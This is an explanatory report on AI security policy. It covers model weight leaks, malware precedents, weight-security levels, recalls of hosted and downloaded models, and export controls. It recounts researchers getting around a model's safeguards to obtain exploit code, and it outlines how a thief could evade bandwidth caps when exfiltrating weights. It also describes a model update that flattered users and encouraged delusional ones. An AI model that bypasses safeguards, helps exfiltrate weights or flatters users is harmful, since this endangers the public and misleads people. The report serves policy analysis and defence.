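Filtering could do more in biology. A model can program very well without being trained on anything about growing viruses, so a developer could remove much of that material with little loss to most customers. Biologists would lose a useful assistant, and the developer would have to filter the text from the start of training. The developer would also have to guess correctly which parts of ordinary biology an attacker could use.

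## What happens after software or model weights leak

Leaving dangerous material out of a model helps a developer that plans to publish the weights. A developer that plans to keep them private worries instead about theft or accidental release. The best measurements of what could happen after a leak come from malware, because researchers have timed its spread and traced who reused it.

### Seventy-five thousand machines in ten minutes

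A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The simplest kind picks internet addresses at random and tries to break into whatever it finds there. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with an equation from the study of epidemics. Let a be the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of machines that each infected one can break into per unit of time at the start. Then

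da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The factor (1 − a) is there because more and more attempts hit machines that the worm already has. The solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) ÷ (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has half the machines. In the early stages, infections double every (ln 2) ÷ K. The model assumes that all infected machines attack at the same rate and that nobody repairs any of them during the outbreak.

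SQL Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, which makes K about 0.08 per second. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. If it started on one machine, the formula gives 138 seconds to infect half of them and 165 seconds to infect 90%.

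The Slammer worm's growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer was only 404 bytes long, so a 1-terabyte model file is about 2.5 billion times as large.

Many network administrators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, reports that Slammer had no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and an American city's emergency-call terminals.

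Repairs made before an outbreak slow a worm. When the Code Red worm first spread widely in July 2001, each infected machine could initially compromise about 1.8 others per hour, a rate called K. When the worm revived on August 1, K was about 0.7. The program hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40% of its July level.

### The NSA's tool and its later users

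The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and kept it secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it on April 14, 2017. Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018), in *EternalBlue*, report that the release contained 30 such tools and a program that let users choose one and launch it with a few typed commands. Attackers could therefore rely on much of the NSA's skill and use EternalBlue without understanding the flaw.

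Microsoft had issued a fix on March 14, a month before the release, but many people didn't install it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers before the attack that made EternalBlue famous.

That attack, WannaCry, came on May 12, four weeks after the leak. It spread as a worm, locked people's files and demanded payment. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Every infected health service organisation either had not installed the fix or was running an unsupported version of Windows, although the service's technical agency had sent warnings in March and April.

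WannaCry stopped locking computers that same evening because a researcher registered a web address that acted as a kill switch. Its code tried to contact that address before locking a machine, and did nothing if it got an answer.

NotPetya followed on June 27. Its makers, whom the US government identified as Russian military officers, hid it in Ukrainian tax software. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, says NotPetya could use EternalBlue but usually spread more effectively with stolen passwords. One unpatched computer could therefore expose patched ones on the same network. According to Unit 42, a security research group, NotPetya tried EternalBlue only on nearby machines, which helps explain why it didn't spread across the internet as WannaCry did. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) says the officers'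 malware caused nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims alone.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison understates how far software can spread, since criminals and a foreign army could use EternalBlue at the same time. It also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who can block EternalBlue with a software update but can't stop a missile that way.

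### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai infected cameras, home routers and video recorders by trying common passwords, many of them factory settings, and used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, found that Mirai started on August 1, 2016 and at first doubled every 75 minutes, much more slowly than Slammer. Its source code appeared on a hacking forum on September 30.

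By mid-October, newer versions controlled by others had overtaken the original. One of them attacked Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, on October 21. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no equipment, which suggests many operators, though they could not tie each group to a different one. In late November, a version that exploited a flaw in routers briefly pushed the total to 600,000 infected devices.

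Three months later the total was about 100,000. The German company Deutsche Telekom had quickly repaired its customers' routers, and infections fell by 80–98% on several South American and Vietnamese networks, probably because the operators took action. Restarting a device also removed the infection, although the device could soon be reinfected.

None of this withdrew the source code. VPNCentral's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals* reports that Cloudflare, an internet security company, considers the much larger Aisuru network a descendant of Mirai. In March 2026, authorities in several countries acted against four networks, including Aisuru, that had together infected more than 3 million devices (SecurityWeek, *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation*, 2026). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Kimwolf, a variant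 of Aisuru, had already slowed somewhat after a security company publicised the flaw it was using.

### How LLaMA got out

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan.

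Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but people kept sharing the files. Within weeks, a programmer had the smaller versions running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to turn the smallest one into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions much like a commercial chatbot. They soon took their public demonstration offline, but had already published the training data and the code. The Stanford team had Meta's permission to use the weights, but the leak let people without permission repeat the work.

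In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use them. Meta had long favoured open research, so it might have done this even without the leak.

LLaMA is a discouraging precedent for letting approved researchers download a dangerous model. Meta had no technical way to stop them from sharing the weights, and one leak was enough to make them widely available. No obvious disaster followed, but that is not very reassuring because LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026.

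### When the leak is code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic made a packaging mistake in a release of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. The release included a 59.8-megabyte file that revealed about 512,000 lines of source code, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026). People made thousands of copies within hours, and a rewrite in other programming languages soon became very popular.

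This was application code, which runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to the model. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so nobody could use the leak to run Claude independently. But competitors could study how Anthropic gets a model to carry out long tasks. A rewrite of the code is also harder to suppress than a copy, because copyright protects a program's text but not the ideas behind it.

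Takedown requests can work quickly on a single platform. On November 20, 2026, thieves distributed files from the Xbox version of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. The next day, programmers posted a project called Leonida that was meant to run the game on ordinary PCs, so that players would not need a modified console. Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026) reports that the publisher, Take-Two, got GitHub to disable Leonida and its copies, 3,007 repositories in all. About a week later, GitHub disabled two more such projects and roughly 6,100 copies, according to 松本's *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (2026).

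### Guarding the first copy

A developer controls every copy of its software or model weights only until they leak. Until then, it can decide who may access the files, which machines may store them and what may leave the building. To limit the damage after a leak, it depends on platforms to remove copies, network operators to block traffic and millions of users to install patches.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack model weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

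| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
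| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Their recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access, and preparing for disloyal employees.

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence which level they have reached. That information isn't public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders. That corresponds roughly to SL3. The first version of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, so probably no developer had reached that level by then.

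Companies have a good reason not to publish their security weaknesses. But this secrecy means that governments and customers have to take a company's word for how well it protects a dangerous model, unless an outside inspector checks.

Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to train them. RAND notes in a later report that a company can keep its weights in one place, while its methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A rival that learns the methods still has to pay for a training run, though it may be much cheaper.

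### Slowing the file on its way out

The size of a large model gives its owner one physical advantage over a thief. A hosted model has to send answers to customers, but text takes up very little space. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second. If the operator caps outgoing data at 10% above this, a thief has 3.2 megabits per second to spare, and a 1-terabyte file takes

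8 × 10¹² ÷ (3.2 × 10⁶) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days, compared with 2.2 hours on an open gigabit connection. If the security staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief has about a 5% chance of finishing unnoticed.

Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 protections. They need careful management because spare capacity grows when customers are asleep. If traffic in the example fell by half and the cap stayed the same, the thief could finish in under five days. A data centre that sends out video would need a much higher cap. The thief could also shrink the file by rounding off the weights, which would lower the model's quality somewhat, or bribe an employee to carry it out on a storage card.

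A cap of 3.2 megabits per second does little to protect small files. At that speed, a 10-gigabyte model would take about seven hours to send, and a file the size of the one that exposed Claude Code would take two and a half minutes. The cap doesn't stop distillation, because the competitor trains on answers that the data centre is supposed to send.

### What a worm gets from its victims

Slammer's author needed hardly any equipment, because 75,000 victims supplied the servers, electricity and bandwidth. Mirai could run on a cheap camera. A model as large as Kimi K3, by contrast, needs dozens of specialised chips. An attacker might rent such chips or break into servers that have them, but the model could not spread across ordinary home computers as a worm does. If the largest models leaked, many more computers would probably store the weights than run them. People quickly got LLaMA running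 on laptops, which suggests that hardware requirements give much less protection for small models.

In another respect, the malware cases are too encouraging a guide to model leaks. Each outbreak depended on particular weaknesses, so defenders could limit it by repairing a flaw or changing a password. A model that is good at finding flaws can be used to look for another after each repair. Defenders with similar models would still have to install every repair, and in 2017 some English hospitals had not installed one two months after its release.

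## Recalling and repairing hosted models, downloaded weights and physical goods

A software fix works only once it is installed. WannaCry reached English hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix because they had not installed it. Car recalls similarly depend on owners bringing their cars in. The developer of a hosted AI model, however, can change it or switch it off without customers doing anything.

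### Why owners ignore a free repair

When an American car has a safety defect, the manufacturer has to write to the owners and offer a free repair. The law doesn't make individual owners accept it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, measures success with a completion rate:

vehicles repaired ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

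NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls by major manufacturers from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarter of a recall, 61% of the vehicles had been to a dealer and were safe. The yearly figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022.

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, gives several reasons why owners don't respond to recalls. A repair may take a long drive and a day without the car, and many people won't bother unless the fault frightens them. Some never hear of the recall because the letter goes to an old address. Others learn that the parts haven't arrived yet and lose interest. About 80% of vehicles were repaired when manufacturers offered a repair within 60 days, compared with about 50% when the wait was over a year. Older cars are repaired less often because they have usually changed hands and are no longer serviced by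 the manufacturer's dealers.

Manufacturers also need to know who the owners are. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicles recalled in 2024, but only about 25% for separate vehicle equipment. The rates differ mainly because states register vehicles, so manufacturers can find most owners. Nobody keeps a register of the people who have downloaded an AI model and passed it on.

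The largest American recall involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. Heat and moisture degraded the propellant in their inflators, which could then burst in a crash and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports at least 28 deaths in the United States since 2009.

The Takata air bag repairs have taken many years. By December 2016, manufacturers had replaced 12.5 million inflators, about 18% of those they would eventually have to replace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). By January 2021, they had repaired or accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). The share has since reached 91%, and Consumer Reports' *Takata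 Airbag Recall* cites an estimate that 4.8 million repairs were still outstanding in July 2026.

Repeated attempts to reach owners didn't always work. In January 2021 an airbag inflator killed the driver of a Honda that had been under recall since 2011. Honda had tried to reach the car's owners more than 100 times, by letter, phone, email and personal visit, but the driver was not the registered owner. But blunt warnings can help a great deal. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018.

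Manufacturers can now fix some faults by sending new software to the car. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates because the owner has to do very little. This method could fix all or part of the fault in about 4.4 million of the 29 million vehicles recalled in 2025.

### Flaws that stay open after the fix

Computer software can also update itself, but many organisations prefer to install fixes by hand, because an update may break something or force them to restart an important machine. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 looked at flaws that the US government had listed because attackers were already using them. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of these flaws once a patch was available, and still had not fixed about 8% after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for a newly listed flaw within five days.

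The next year's report covered firewalls and similar devices that attackers can reach directly because they sit at the edge of a company's network. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in these devices by the end of the year.

Warning operators about a software flaw helps in roughly the way that recall letters help with cars. In 2014 the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric and his colleagues studied Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read a server's memory. About three weeks after the flaw became public, they emailed some of the operators whose servers still had it. Just over a week later, 39.5% of them had fixed it, compared with 26.8% of a group not yet contacted. The emails clearly worked, but most recipients still hadn't fixed the flaw.

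### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

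The US government learned of Amazon's report and responded with an order based on export law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight, less than seven hours after the order.

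Anthropic complied but objected. The government's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail, and the company argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

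On June 26 the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, to a group of American organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

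Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses. Their draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

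The Amazon technique would probably have rated low on that scale. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But the government brought Fable 5 back after a new classifier and some promises about the future, without any change to the underlying model. This suggests that officials did not think the model itself was too dangerous to release.

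Anthropic cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 in an evening, whereas the car industry took about ten years to deal with 91% of the Takata inflators. But Anthropic could not take back what the model had already produced. Anyone who had used it to find a software flaw between June 9 and June 12 still knew about the flaw.

### Rolling back a flatterer

A developer can also replace a faulty hosted model with the previous version, so customers lose hardly any service. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging people who seemed delusional.

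OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a rollback on April 28 that took about a day. The company later said it had changed the rewards used in training, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened an existing check on flattery. Its automated tests and trials with a small share of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though a few expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

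So a quick remedy still depends on somebody noticing the fault. With GPT-4o this took only days because hundreds of millions of people were using the same version and many complained in public. A subtler fault, such as slightly worse medical advice, might have lasted for months.

### What an easy switch-off costs

The same control lets a developer remove a model that customers depend on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had built their work around the older model, and some described it as a friend. Customers had no way to keep the model themselves, but OpenAI could easily restore it at any time, and did so for paying customers within days.

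When a provider withdraws a hosted model, products that other businesses have built on it may stop working. By contrast, most car owners with a recalled airbag can keep driving while they wait for the part. A business can prepare by testing its software on a second model, ideally from another company.

The June order also showed how much power hosting gives governments. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Bove adds that the government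 might switch off the company's models again whenever it chooses.

This power is useful if a model turns out to be dangerous, since officials may have only hours to act. But they can use it just as quickly on weak evidence, or to punish a company that has annoyed the government. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the June order, but the order gave so little detail that the suspicion was hard to dismiss. Requiring the government to publish its reasons within a few days, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would make abuse harder while preserving most of the speed.

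A more selective order, cutting off only foreign nationals, would require a developer to know every user's nationality, and many people would dislike handing over a passport to use a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells companies to consider whether they need such checks.

Foreign customers also learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that this will push these customers towards open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order, and advertised that any business could run the model on its own machines.

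Graylin and Rosenwasser describe that release as a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, to a majority in 2026. Their article came out less than three weeks after the order, so most of that rise must have happened earlier and for other reasons, such as price. The order probably strengthened an existing trend.

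### Taking weights off a website

GLM-5.2 was released under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model with almost no conditions. If someone found a dangerous ability in it, Z.ai could remove the files from its own page and publish a safer version, but it could not make anyone delete copies of the old one.

Developers have tried withdrawing weights a few times. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, because the team had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights soon put copies online.

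Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions, had been public for nearly two years when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a public explanation. Runway had published it in October 2022 as a file of about 4 gigabytes. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported that a collection of images used to train Stable Diffusion contained child sexual abuse material, and recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

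Runway's removal of the model mostly inconvenienced programmers. Software that fetched it from the original address stopped working until somebody changed the address. Volunteers put a copy on another page of the same website, which the licence allowed, and thousands of modified versions stayed online. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

Other recalls also work as well as they do because owners benefit from the fix, an incentive that is missing for the most worrying users of downloaded weights. A driver with a faulty airbag is better off with a new one, and a hospital is better off with patched computers, so both mainly need reminders and a convenient repair. Honest users might well delete a dangerous model if its developer asked them to, but someone who downloaded it to make abusive pictures or plan an attack would be worse off with the safer version.

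### The copies that survive

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 1,000 cars with equally dangerous airbags, and 990 owners get the repair. The recall has removed 99% of the danger. The other ten cars are still unsafe, but they can't make the repaired ones unsafe again. (With Takata the gain was probably a little smaller than the repair rate suggests, because the unrepaired cars are mostly old and their propellant gets worse with age.)

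Now suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a model and its developer asks them all to delete it. If each person does so with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives among n holders is

dⁿ

With d = 0.99 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average ten copies survive, the same number as with the cars, but any one of them can be copied to replace the rest. If the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours, as in the earlier example, ten become 1,280 in about 15 hours. Physical recalls can also be reversed slightly. In 2021 Ford recalled about 154,000 vehicles because its dealers might have fitted them with old Takata inflators still in stock, though each inflator could go into only one car.

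The chance of removing every copy depends heavily on how many people have one:

| Number of holders | Each deletes with probability 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.005% |

A recall of model weights could work if the developer had given them to only ten trusted laboratories and none had shared or lost a copy. Some car recalls do reach every vehicle. According to NHTSA, a 2020 Fiat Chrysler recall repaired all of the about 700 vehicles it covered. But the manufacturer could look up the owners, whereas after a public release of weights nobody would have a full list of the people with copies.

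The 0.004% figure unrealistically assumes that the deletions are independent. If all 1,000 people used the same software and it automatically deleted the file, most copies might vanish together, and the chance of complete removal would be far higher. But anyone who wanted to keep the model could copy it to a disconnected drive beforehand, and if even one person is certain to keep a copy, the chance of complete removal is zero.

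As with blocking pirate sites, partial success still helps against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fake nude pictures, but it helps less against harms that a single determined person could cause.

### Do old weights still matter?

One reply is that nobody needs to recall an old model, because once better models appear, attackers lose interest in it and defenders use the better models to fix the weaknesses it could find.

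The first half of this reply is weaker than it sounds. If attackers switch from an old open-weight model to a more capable new one, recalling the old model would achieve little, but only because the danger has moved to the new one. People also don't always switch to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular long after better image models came out, because it ran on cheap home computers and users had made thousands of add-ons for it. Old weights can also become more useful for a while as people train them further and connect them to new tools.

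Better defences do reduce the danger, at least from hacking. Suppose an old model can find 30 flaws in a widely used program, and defenders with a newer model have found and fixed 28 of them. An attacker using the old model can then find only two flaws on a fully updated computer, but still all 30 on one that nobody has updated. Verizon's figures suggest that a fair number of computers have still not been updated a year later.

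Americans also scrap about 4.5% of their cars each year, so the number with unrepaired airbags falls even when a recall stalls. Model files don't wear out, and keeping one costs almost nothing. No patch would make an old model harmless if it can generate abusive pictures. A model that could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus would also stay dangerous, even after better models came out, until vaccines and the screening of DNA orders had improved enough to stop its user.

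## Export law and information that is already public

Nobody can recall a published model, so a government that wants to keep one from spreading has to act before publication. In the United States, the most developed legal tool for this is export control, which first covered physical goods such as weapons and machine tools and later expanded to software and know-how.

### Lists, licences and the public domain

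Governments that control exports keep lists of sensitive items with technical specifications, and exporters must apply for a licence before sending a listed item abroad. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, "catch-all" controls can also cover unlisted items bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme.

Export control lists include "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology is much harder to police than goods because customs officers don't see a blueprint that an engineer emails abroad. SIPRI notes that enforcement therefore depends on methods such as audits and digital forensics. Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country.

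Governments generally exempt information in the public domain from export controls. The American exemption, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, applies to software and technology that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives two reasons for such exemptions: controlling widely available information would be futile, and it would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

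The exemption has also covered publishing itself. Under older official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*), a scientist needed no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal, because the planned publication would make the results public. As a result, someone who needs a licence to send a file to a single foreign customer may not need one to publish it worldwide.

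US export controls generally exempt published information, but they still cover some published encryption software and any files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The government added the gun exception in 2020, seven years after a Texas group posted plans for a plastic pistol. People had downloaded those plans about 100,000 times before the State Department told the group to take them down. Both exceptions cover files that make a machine do something, as model weights do, so the government could try to add a third exception for weights.

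### When encryption was a munition

Until the end of 1996, American export law classed most strong encryption software as a munition, along with missiles and tanks. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Somebody posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had it. In 1993 the federal government began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. It dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, people in many countries were using PGP.

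The rules treated paper differently from disks. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook with encryption source code printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the following year. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed a later version in books totaling about 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned them and corrected the errors, which gave foreigners a copy of the code without anyone exporting it illegally.

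Nobody could print a large AI model this way, because a trillion weights at 5,000 to a page would fill 200 million pages. Developers also don't need to print the weights, since the exemption for published information now covers websites.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department refused to let him publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, or a paper describing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that a district court held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, on the narrower ground that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein post his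 work before the court could rule. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

The government was already relaxing its controls. In late 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. In January 2000 it let companies sell mass-market products of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein's case probably contributed, but so did American software companies, which were losing sales. A 1999 George Washington University survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

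The controls did little to stop anyone who went looking for PGP, but for several years they kept strong encryption out of the products that most people abroad used by default. This mattered to intelligence agencies that were collecting messages in bulk. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, gave foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student used about 120 computers to find the key to one message from the export version in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (roughly 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

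The weak versions also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

R Street's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions on open weights, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only affects who can use it easily. The encryption controls mostly affected who could use encryption easily. AI might differ in one respect, because a good mathematician with a home computer could write strong encryption but could not afford to train a frontier model. Foreigners who can't get an American model may therefore have to wait some time for an equivalent.

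### Category 4E091

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers most export controls, created category 4E091 for them as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that BIS worried about evasion because weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly once someone has copied them.

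The category covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories were excepted, subject to security conditions in some places. BIS would normally refuse applications for the rest of the world. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained on chips subject to American controls. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this abroad.

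Published weights were exempt. BIS reasoned that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two further exemptions. One was for closed models that a company had made by giving a published model a limited amount of extra training. The other was for any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If C is the number of operations used to train that published model, the threshold for a licence was in effect

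max(10²⁶, C)

If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. This made some sense, since there is little point in guarding a model no better than one anybody can download. But it also meant that any developer anywhere could loosen the American rule by publishing a model trained with enough operations. And because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, a closed model could be more dangerous than an open one trained with more operations and still need no licence.

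In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before the rule's main licensing requirements were due to take effect. It formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS states there that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Some accounts date the rescission earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

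When BIS created category 4E091, it did not believe that any existing model met the definition. The category therefore provides no evidence of how well a licence requirement for weights would work in practice.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 did not depend on that category. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but none had been nearly as broad.

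Commerce cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce didn't explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

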